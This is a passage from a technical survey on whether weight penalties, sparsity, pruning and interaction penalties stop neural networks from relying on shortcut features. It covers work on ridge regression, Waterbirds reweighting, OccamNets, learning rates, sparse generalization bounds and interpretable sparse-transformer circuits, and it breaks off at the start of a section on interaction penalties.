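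Without a penalty, and with more examples than weights, the expected covariance is exactly zero because least squares recovers the true weights, apart from noise errors that average out. With a penalty, the covariance at first rises as λ increases. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the covariance is still rising at the λ that gives the lowest ordinary test loss, provided there is enough data and the core part's variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The covariance falls again only under much heavier penalties, which shrink all of the model's outputs toward zero.

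A version with just two input variables shows why. Suppose that the core and the background each have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.9, and that the label equals the core. With unlimited data, the best weights are

core weight = (1 + λ − 0.81) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

background weight = 0.9 × λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81)

| λ | Core weight | Background weight | Background weight as a share of core weight |
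|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 88% |

The sum of squares is smaller when weight is spread across inputs. If two inputs were always equal, a weight of 0.5 on each would give the same output as a weight of 1 on one of them, but the sum of squares would be 0.5 instead of 1. Here the background is only a rough copy of the core, so spreading the weight causes some error, but as λ grows, the smaller penalty makes up for more of that error. The background weight peaks at a λ of about 0.44 and then declines, but the last column keeps rising. A very heavy penalty therefore lowers the covariance without shifting the model toward the core feature.

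The penalty is still useful when data are limited and noisy. Without it, the weights partly fit the noise, and Bombari and Mondelli proved that the test loss falls at first as λ rises from zero. The background also helps the model classify ordinary test images, as long as boats in them still tend to appear with blue water, so a developer who tunes λ on such images will choose a value at which the model uses the background.

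The analysis also explains why simple cues benefit most. The pixels of a background tend to vary together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation between images. Small weights on those patterns can change the output a lot, and small weights add little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. When they evened out the variation in the backgrounds before training, the models relied less on the backgrounds.

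Turning the penalty off doesn't stop neural networks from relying on shortcuts. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on colored digits and on the boats and trucks, and the networks relied on the incidental cue even with λ near zero. For wide networks with random hidden weights, where only the last layer is trained, they proved that the predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive λ, even when the network's own λ is zero. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the units. In one experiment it was about 0.05 for tanh units. For almost linear units it was about 0.005, and reliance on the shortcut nearly disappeared. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose hidden layers are also trained, as they are in nearly all networks in use.

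### Larger networks and reweighted groups

If a wide network behaves as though it had a penalty, a smaller one might be safer. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that smaller networks are safer when trained with reweighting, which gives each example from a small group more influence on the loss. In Waterbirds, for example, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

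With reweighting, moving from a small model to a large one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.4% to 57.6%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits and the incidental cue is gender, it fell from 74.4% to below 40%. Average accuracy improved with model size.

A small model can't memorize the 56 waterbirds, so it can reduce their heavily weighted loss only by learning something about birds. Once a large model has memorized them, their loss is almost zero, and weighting it heavily has little effect. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the harm grows with the majority's share of the data and with how clean the shortcut is compared with the core feature. In a linear model, they traced the harm to a bias toward memorizing as few examples as possible. A model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorize exceptions in every group,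 while one that relies on a clean shortcut has to memorize only the minority. The researchers had more success with large models when they discarded majority examples until the groups were balanced.

Most developers can't reweight because they don't have group labels. In ordinary training, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every network size. Pham, Chan and colleagues, in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, found that larger image and language networks trained this way did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and sometimes did better. In these studies, shrinking the network helped only when the loss already gave the rare examples extra weight, so it is not a remedy by itself.

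### Letting easy images leave early

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) limits how much of the network each image uses instead of limiting the whole network. An OccamNet passes an image through several blocks of layers and can exit with an answer after an early block. A small gate at each exit learns to predict whether the answer there is correct. If the gate predicts an error, the image continues to the next block.

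OccamNets also restrict how much of the image they use. Each exit makes a separate prediction for every location in the image and then averages the predictions. During training, if a location gives the correct class a lower probability than average, a penalty pushes its prediction toward equal probabilities for all classes. The final answer then depends on fewer regions.

Shrestha and colleagues added both features to ResNet-18 and tested it on three datasets whose test images break the correlations in the training images. In Biased MNIST, properties such as the digit's color, its size and the letters around it each match the digit 95% of the time. COCO-on-Places puts objects on misleading scenes. BAR contains photographs of actions such as climbing, with different settings in the training and test images. The table compares the OccamNet with the ordinary ResNet-18 and with Predictive Group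 Invariance, the strongest of the four existing methods they tried on the ordinary ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Predictive Group Invariance | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 36.8% | 48.6% | 65.0% |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6% | 42.7% | 43.4% |
| BAR | 51.3% | 53.6% | 52.6% |

The gain on Biased MNIST is large, and the OccamNet did not need the group labels that the competing method used there. On BAR, the gain of 1.3 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The early exits and the penalty on image regions both contributed on the two datasets where Shrestha and colleagues removed them one at a time. With only the final exit, accuracy fell to the level of the ordinary network. Without the penalty, accuracy was 48.2% on Biased MNIST and 37.1% on COCO-on-Places.

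The training procedure also gives later exits more weight on images that earlier exits can't handle. This reweighting can't explain most of the gains, because using equal weights lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places and raised it by 1.3 points on Biased MNIST. A more serious reservation is that, for these two datasets, Shrestha and colleagues chose their settings using validation images without the correlations, which developers who don't know about a shortcut wouldn't have.

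On Biased MNIST, the restriction on regions kept the OccamNet from relying on the letters near a digit, but not on the digit's color. The network was 64.7% accurate when the nearby letter was the usual one for that digit and 65.1% accurate when it wasn't. For color, accuracy fell from 96.3% when the digit had its usual color to 61.5% when it didn't. The network can ignore the letters because they occupy their own part of the image. The color is in the same pixels as the digit, so a penalty on the number of regions can't separate the two.

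Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that networks with few parameters, or with little training, rely more on shortcuts, but respond that an OccamNet can still use its full depth on images that need it. On Biased MNIST, 59.8% of the test images left at the first available exit and 13.3% went through the whole network, while on BAR more than half went through the whole network. On more ordinary data, the OccamNet was nearly as accurate as the standard ResNet-18. Its top five guesses included the correct class 92.1% of the time on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, compared with 92.6% for ResNet-18.

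### Large training steps compared with explicit penalties

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can have as much effect as a penalty. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on datasets in which the core feature always predicts the label and the shortcut nearly always does. In Colored MNIST, a digit's color matches its shape in 97.5% of the training images. In their ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, each image combines a digit with a photograph. The label follows the photograph, and the digit matches it in 90% of the training images. In the test images, the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

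They varied one setting at a time in a ResNet-18: the learning rate, the L1 and L2 penalties, focal loss (which gives more weight to difficult examples) and ASAM (a training method designed to find flat solutions). The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy across the values tried for each.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% |
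| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 25.9–40.4% |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 46.9–48.3% |

Barsbey and colleagues emphasize the learning rate, but their L1 and L2 results are more relevant to penalties. Each penalty, at its best strength, comes within about three points of the best learning rate, and adding L2 to a high learning rate improves results further. Explicit penalties on the weights can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut. The flatness method works on one dataset but helps much less on the other. The highest figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best setting requires test images in which the shortcut fails.

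Large learning rates also made the networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of each network and measured how much of its accuracy remained. On Colored MNIST, the average share of accuracy retained rose from 26% to 80% as the learning rate increased. With an L1 penalty, it reached 86%.

The evidence suggests that large steps help by giving counterexamples to the shortcut more influence on training, not by producing simpler networks. Networks learn the shortcut first, so early in training they get the counterexamples wrong. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which makes the network more confident. Confident mistakes have by far the highest loss, so the few counterexamples then dominate the training signal and push the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues call this an implicit reweighting of the data. They found that the larger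 the counterexamples' peak share of the loss, the better the final network did on the test images.

Sparse activity in the network's units appeared only at learning rates higher than those that first improved accuracy, so Barsbey and colleagues regard it as a by-product rather than the cause of the improvement. The growing weights don't fit the simplicity account either. Large steps make a network more complex in this phase of training if complexity is measured by the weight norm, but simpler if it is measured by compressibility.

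The effect also appeared in natural photographs, but was weaker. With the Swin Transformer, a larger, modern network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across the learning rates tried.

### Training against the simplicity bias

If networks rely on the simplest cue, designers could train them to use others. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trains many classifiers at once and penalizes them for resembling one another. For each training image, the method calculates every classifier's input gradient, which indicates how the output would respond to small changes in each part of the input. The penalty grows when two classifiers' gradients point in the same direction, which pushes the classifiers to rely on different cues.

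They tested the method on collages of four small images from different datasets. Each image predicted the label perfectly in training. To see which images a classifier used, they randomized all but one and measured the classifier's accuracy, where chance is 50%. The table gives the result for the best classifier on each test.

| Training | MNIST digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
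|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 classifiers, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient (L1) | 98.9% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 96 classifiers with the diversity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that image predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary classifiers relied on the same digit, despite starting from different random weights. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, barely changed this. The penalty on the input gradient, which favors another kind of simplicity (functions that change slowly), left the shortcut fully in place. With the diversity penalty, for each of the harder cues, some classifiers learned it nearly as well as the architecture allowed.

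The designers still have to choose one of the classifiers. All of them do well on the training data, so the choice needs outside information, such as a few images where the cues point to different labels or a person who inspects what each classifier relies on. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever classifier did best on the test set, which assumes a perfect choice. Even so, the gains on natural images were small. On BAR, the diversity penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%, but a standard penalty on gradients or outputs that had not helped with the collages did about as well, at 67.0%.

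In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered the bias by changing the activation function that each unit in a network applies to its input. Earlier work had linked the bias to the usual choice, rectified linear units. The researchers repeatedly trained small networks with a given activation function, measured their performance on held-out data, and adjusted the function's shape to improve it.

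Learning the activation function barely improved image classification. The search started from the rectified linear function and ended at a smooth variant very close to one already in wide use. On other tasks, the usual bias toward simplicity hurt performance. Networks with learned activation functions did better when they had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, and on 16 tabular datasets they closed the gap with decision trees. Teney, Jiang and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples. More complex networks predicted numbers more accurately, while the best level of complexity for tabular data varied by dataset.

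They also returned to images combining digits and photographs, now with ten classes and no counterexamples in training. Ordinary networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. Networks relied more on the photographs when they used an activation function tuned on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. With long enough training, these networks went back to relying on the digits, so the designers had to stop training early.

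The good result for image classification is consistent with this, because the training and test images came from the same source, so a shortcut would have worked on both.

### What separates help from harm

In these experiments, a weight penalty sometimes reduced reliance on the shortcut, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect. Much of the difference comes from the share of counterexamples in the training data. Without any, a network can rely on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR and make no errors, so a complexity penalty does not push it away from the digit. When 10% of the pairs are mismatched, as in the dataset of Barsbey and colleagues, relying on the digit gives the wrong answer for 5,000 training images. The network has to memorize those images or learn to recognize the photographs, and a complexity penalty can fall more heavily on memorizing.

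Whether penalizing complexity reduces reliance on shortcuts depends on how much more complex the core feature is than the shortcut. Recognizing a digit's shape is only slightly more complex than recognizing its color, and the best networks on Colored MNIST scored above 94%. Recognizing photographs is much harder than recognizing digits, and on MNIST-CIFAR no setting in the table reached 50%. The amount of data also matters, as in the description-length calculation.

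A third possibility is that a penalized network misclassifies the counterexamples. The ridge model does this, fitting the training data less accurately in exchange for smaller weights. Barsbey and colleagues generally trained their networks until they classified every training image correctly, which rules this out and may be why the L2 penalty helped there. Reweighting increases the loss from misclassifying counterexamples without requiring a perfect fit. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds, combined a strong L2 penalty with a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the same penalty didn't solve the problem in ordinary training, where so few images have mismatched birds and backgrounds that a strongly penalized network can keep its weights small by misclassifying them.

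## Does sparsity remove shortcuts or only make them easier to see?

An L2 penalty makes weights small but seldom makes them zero, because shrinking a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers the sum of squares by only 0.0001. The same change lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.01, so an L1 penalty pushes many weights all the way to zero and produces a sparse model, which uses few connections or few inputs. Such a model might have no room for a shortcut. If it does contain one, people might find it by inspecting the few parts that are left. There is better evidence that sparsity makes shortcuts easier to find than that it removes them.

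### Sparse inputs, weights and activations

A model has sparse inputs if its answer depends on only a few of the input variables. A linear model has one weight per input, so an L1 penalty directly limits the number of inputs in use. In a deep network, each input feeds many units, and an input has no effect only if all of its weights are zero.

A model has sparse weights if few of its connections are nonzero. Besides an L1 penalty, two common ways to achieve this are a hard limit and pruning. A hard limit keeps a fixed number of the largest weights after every training step and sets the rest to zero. Pruning deletes weights, usually the smallest ones, from a fully trained network. Developers often train the network a little more afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

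Activations are sparse if few units are active on any one input, though different inputs may activate different units. Designers can cap the number of active units or choose an activation function that makes units compete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such function and notes that later layers can amplify the signals it suppresses.

A network can be sparse in one of these ways but not the others. For example, even if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the network's output may still depend on every pixel.

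### A guarantee for rules that use few features

The classic guarantee for short rules holds only if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a version for rules that depend on few inputs, and this version allows the source to change. In the paper's example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel is always red. The network might swap its answers on a photo where that pixel is yellow, because a rule that swaps them whenever the pixel isn't red fits the training photos exactly as well as the intended rule.

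Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle has the same structure. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally. Goodman argued that we can't call grue the more complicated idea just because its definition mentions a date, since people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green."

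Aaronson and colleagues count input features instead of words. Suppose the input consists of the time and the type of stone, emerald or sapphire. The rule that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue uses only the type of stone, while the grue rule also uses the time. A learner limited to one feature therefore gets the right rule. This result depends on how the input is divided into features. If the input instead included a variable that matched the type of stone before 2030 and reversed it afterwards, the grue rule would need only that variable. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience arrives in distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels.

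For their theorem, suppose that the true rule uses at most k of n input features and that the number of training examples is at least

C × (d + k × ln n) / ε × ln(1 / (δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that uses at most k features and gets all the training examples right has an error rate of at most ε on the test data. Here d measures how flexible the rules are once the features are fixed (their VC dimension), and C is a constant. The bound includes the term k × ln n because we don't know in advance which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features out of n, and the logarithm of n^k is k × ln n. This term is about 46 for 5 features out of 10,000 and about 69 for 5 out of a million, so it grows slowly as irrelevant features are added.

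The guarantee holds only if the training and test data match on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses, including how those features occur together. All other features can change in any way. Suppose the top-left pixel turns yellow in the test data. This does no harm if the learned rule for telling cats from dogs ignores that pixel, but the guarantee no longer applies if the rule uses it.

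### When the shortcut is the sparser rule

In the red-pixel and grue examples, the unwanted rule is the intended rule plus an unnecessary feature, so limiting the number of features removes it. But a typical shortcut replaces the intended rule with one that uses fewer features. A few pixels near the edge of a photo may be enough to tell water from land, while recognizing the bird takes many. A tight limit on the number of features then excludes the bird rule and leaves the background rule. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because the learned rule relies on the match between backgrounds and birds, which changes in the test images.

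The earlier linear model, with one core input and one background input, can illustrate both cases. With an L1 penalty instead of an L2 penalty, the background weight stays at exactly zero for every λ, and the core weight is 1 − λ/2 until it reaches zero. So the L1 penalty prevents the reliance on the background that the L2 penalty created.

Now suppose the core feature is spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with a variance of 1, and the label is their sum divided by 10. The background is still a single input whose correlation with the label is 0.9. With unlimited data, the best weights under an L1 penalty are as follows.

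| λ | Core weights as a share of their correct values | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 0.42 |
| 0.03 | 28% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.88 |

The correct solution has 100 weights of 0.1, whose absolute values add up to 10, while the background rule needs a single weight of about 0.9. When λ is above about 0.042, the model uses only the background. An L2 penalty is the same for both versions of the core feature, because 100 weights of 0.1 have the same sum of squares as one weight of 1.

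Counterexamples can restore the guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues proved another version of the theorem for test data that only approximately match the training data. Its bound is divided by r, the lowest ratio, across all events, of how common an event is in training to how common it is in testing. If mismatched birds and backgrounds make up 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images, and nothing else changes, r is 0.1. A sparse rule that gets every training image right then needs slightly more than ten times as many examples for the same guarantee. In a dataset like Waterbirds 100%, r is zero, and no number of examples is enough.

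Real data rarely allow a perfect rule, and the guarantee weakens quickly without one. Suppose the best sparse rule gets 2% of the labels wrong in both training and testing. The bound on the learned rule's test error is the sum of the lowest training error (2%) and the lowest combined training and test error (4%), divided by r. If r is 0.1, the bound is 60%, which is worse than guessing.

Pixels are also the wrong features to count, since what matters in an image is usually a combination of many pixels. Aaronson and colleagues extended the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, each of which may involve every input. For 5 combinations of 10,000 inputs, the theorem's search term rises from about 46 to the order of 5 × 10,000, or 50,000. They also show that this term must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

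### Predicting incomes in another state

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on US census data. They trained a linear classifier on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them irrelevant to income. They varied the strength of an L1 penalty to change how many columns the classifier used. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two income classes, for selected penalties.

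| Columns in use | New people in California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and collapsed when the penalty was nearly off. Accuracy in California hardly changed between 102 and 702 columns, so it was almost impossible to predict the collapse from the Californian data. Still, a developer who picked the penalty that did best in California would have used about 449 columns and scored 86.2% in Texas, close to the peak.

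The denser classifiers used columns whose values differed more between the states, which fits the theory. Aaronson and colleagues describe this only as an association because they compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem is about how features occur together. The data also contained no known shortcut. The sparsest classifiers did worse in both states, so a moderate penalty worked best.

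### Pruning with and without a target

Deep networks have no input labeled "bird" or "background," so researchers have looked inside trained networks for a part that relies only on the core feature. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PRUSC, a method that prunes an ordinary network that already relies on a shortcut to find such a part. PRUSC needs no labels for the shortcut.

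1. PRUSC sorts the training images into eight clusters according to the activations just before the network's final layer. In a network that classifies hair color on CelebA, these clusters follow attributes such as gender and beards even more closely than they follow hair color.
2. It selects about a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. The selection includes all images whose label differs from that of most images in their cluster, since these probably contradict the shortcut.
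3. It learns which weights to keep. One part of the objective penalizes the number of weights, and another rewards similar activations for images of the same class from different clusters, and different activations for images within a cluster.
4. It trains the remaining weights briefly on the selected images.

PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues also used a set of skin photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases had colored patches stuck to the skin and no malignant case did. To test the network on malignant cases with patches, which it had never seen in training, they pasted patches into some malignant test images. PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy on this test from 34.4% to 75.1%.

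Le and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out how much sparsity contributed. The next table shows results on CelebA for a smaller network, whose worst-group accuracy was 48.5% before any treatment. Every row uses the same selected images.

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRUSC | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| PRUSC without the objective that breaks up clusters | 41.8% | 91.5% |
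| PRUSC without the final training | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Final training without pruning | 78.9% | 87.9% |

When only a sparsity penalty guided the pruning, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than before treatment and far lower than after treatment without pruning. Average accuracy was the highest in the table, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the network with the lowest worst-group accuracy. Targeted pruning helped, but the selected images alone gave most of the improvement.

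On CelebA, PRUSC worked best when it removed 40% to 50% of the weights. Beyond 70%, both average and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. Le and colleagues had been encouraged by a toy problem in which randomly removing half of a network's weights made it rely less on the simpler of two cues. The result for plain pruning on CelebA suggests that this doesn't carry over to photographs.

An earlier paper, *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), offers a reason based on a linear approximation of training in which most examples contain a shortcut. The influence of each group of examples, those with the shortcut and those without, grows with the square of its share of the data. Other things being equal, a 95% majority then has about 360 times as much influence on the weights as a 5% minority, whether or not the objective includes a sparsity penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore aimed their pruning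 at the examples with the lowest loss, which are the most likely to be ones where the shortcut works.

### What plain pruning does to rare groups

Developers usually prune networks so they take fewer resources to run, not to remove shortcuts. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier studies that found pruning harms some classes, groups and unusual examples much more than others. Average accuracy can hide this damage.

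*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggests that some of a network's information about particular groups may be stored in very few neurons. Switching off the one to three neurons with the largest weights or gradients changed accuracy by different amounts for different groups.

Pruned language models also seem to fall back on common associations. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) tested this with questions about social groups that a model could answer with "unknown" if it had too little information. Pruning 70% of the weights in a version of Gemma reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 92.9% to 33.7%. The share fell from 60.5% to 26.5% for Mistral and from 79.8% to 27.0% for Phi. According to the paper, the pruned models no longer recognize when information is missing and default to the strongest association in their training data. Removing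 70% of a model's weights also damages its general abilities, so some of the answers that replaced "unknown" may be little better than guesses.

Few pruning researchers have measured worst-group accuracy. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first broad comparison of how pruning methods affect it. The paper covers token pruning, which discards image patches and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Papers on the earlier token-pruning methods it lists reported only ordinary accuracy.

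### A shortcut in plain view

A sparse network that still relies on a shortcut may be easier to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. They started with dense models and gradually tightened a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set a mild limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

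The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that still performed it well when they froze every other unit at its average activation. When sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string had 12 units and 9 connections.

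In another task, the model had to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. The circuit detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over all the preceding text, and compared the result with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets among 100 symbols (0.02) give a weaker signal than one among 10 (0.1). From the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

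Relying on bracket density is a shortcut, because density indicates nesting depth only in text of typical length. Sparse weights did not prevent this shortcut. They didn't cause it either, since the dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Sparsity did let people read the rule and work out where it would fail.

A researcher still needed about a day to read a circuit, and Gao and colleagues chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. They also knew which task they were studying, whereas someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have to start from the network itself. They thought starting from the network might be possible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have 41 connections in total. The bracket circuit's components have 283, and following them without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

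The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and making a model of a given size sparser worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A post about the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a drawback worth accepting to get clean circuits.

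### From circuits to single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one can interpret a sparse model without choosing a task first. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. Zeroing one weight, for example, changed predictions at the Python keywords "import" and "from."

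A description of a weight passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The description also had to cover no more than half of the text. On fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had a description that passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

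The sparse models are clearly more readable, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Each description also covers only where a weight matters, not what it does there. The fresh text came from the same source as the original, so the test can't show whether the descriptions would stay accurate after a shortcut stops working.

### Circuits the model does not use

Searching for a small circuit is a kind of training with a complexity penalty, and it can produce its own shortcuts. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on simple English sentences and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. In one task, each sentence contained two names, and the next word had to be a pronoun matching the first. The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search,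 so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second's.

The full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied mainly on the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well on the original examples. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched. Anyone who trusted one of those circuits would report a shortcut the model didn't have, and the same kind of error could presumably hide a real shortcut.

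In another test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicted "is" after male names and "when" after female names, instead of the correct pronouns. The search turned up a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. The circuit for the correct pronouns needed about 10 nodes. Drori attributes these failures to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

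The stage at which the weights become sparse also matters. Zhang pruned vision transformers after ordinary training and compared the circuits for individual classes. Pruning 70% or 90% of the weights split the connections into more separate groups but did not shrink the circuits. In the main comparison, they grew by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points from an average of 15.0% of the network's nodes. So pruning a network to save computation does not necessarily make it easier to check for shortcuts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites a trained model's weights as combinations of sparse parts. Zhang reports that this does give smaller circuits.

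### Sparse final layers

Making one layer sparse may be enough to expose a shortcut. A classifier's final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features from the layer before (2,048 features in ResNet-50). Wong and colleagues (2021), cited by Gao and colleagues, trained this layer to have sparse weights so that people could interpret it. If only a handful of features count toward "waterbird," a person can look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and set the weight to zero for any feature that responds to stretches of water.

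Results on retraining the final layer suggest that people could remove shortcuts by inspecting the features a sparse final layer uses. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, retraining only that layer on images balanced by bird and background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 91.5%. The network had already learned useful features of birds but gave them too little weight. When the researchers selected images without using background labels, accuracy reached only 75.5%. Someone had to know that the background was irrelevant, and inspecting a short list of features is one way to find out. The method is limited because the earlier layers remain dense, and a single feature may respond to both the bird and the water.

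### Do sparse language models rely less on shortcuts?

The studies of weight-sparse language models do not answer this question. Gao and colleagues mainly measured circuit size and how well the models predicted code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not study changes in the source of the text. Drori's sparse model was 89% accurate when the two people had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so breaking the correlation lowered its accuracy, but there is no matching figure for a dense model. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the test with long nested lists, which both sparse and dense models failed.

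## Does penalizing high-order interactions help?

Sparsity limits how many parts a network uses, but does little to limit how the network combines them. A classifier that reads 1,000 pixels might add up 1,000 separate contributions, or its answer might depend on all the pixels jointly. Interaction order measures this joint dependence, and researchers have trained networks with a penalty on it.

### How to measure an interaction

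Two inputs interact if the effect of one on the output depends on whether the other is present. To measure this, researchers hide some inputs, usually by replacing each with its average value, and run the network on the rest. Write v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are visible. The interaction of inputs i and j in the context S is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

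This is the effect of revealing i when j is visible, minus the effect of revealing i when j is hidden. It is zero if the contributions of i and j are additive. The interaction of order m is the average of this difference over all contexts containing m other inputs.

Suppose a function has four inputs, A, B, C and D. It outputs 1 if A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise, so D has no effect. The interaction between A and B is then as follows.

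| Context S | v(S with A and B) | v(S with A) | v(S with B) | v(S) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is 0 at order 0, 0.5 at order 1 (the average of the two middle rows) and 1 at order 2.

In this literature, "order" can mean either the size of the context or the degree, which is the number of variables multiplied together in one term of a formula. A function of low degree can still have strong interactions in large contexts. If the function needs only A and B, for example, their interaction is 1 in every context, so it is as strong in a context of size 2 as in one of size 0. A penalty on interactions in large contexts therefore also penalizes this simple two-variable rule. The experiments on interaction penalties use context size, and the main theory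 uses degree.

### Training a network toward low orders

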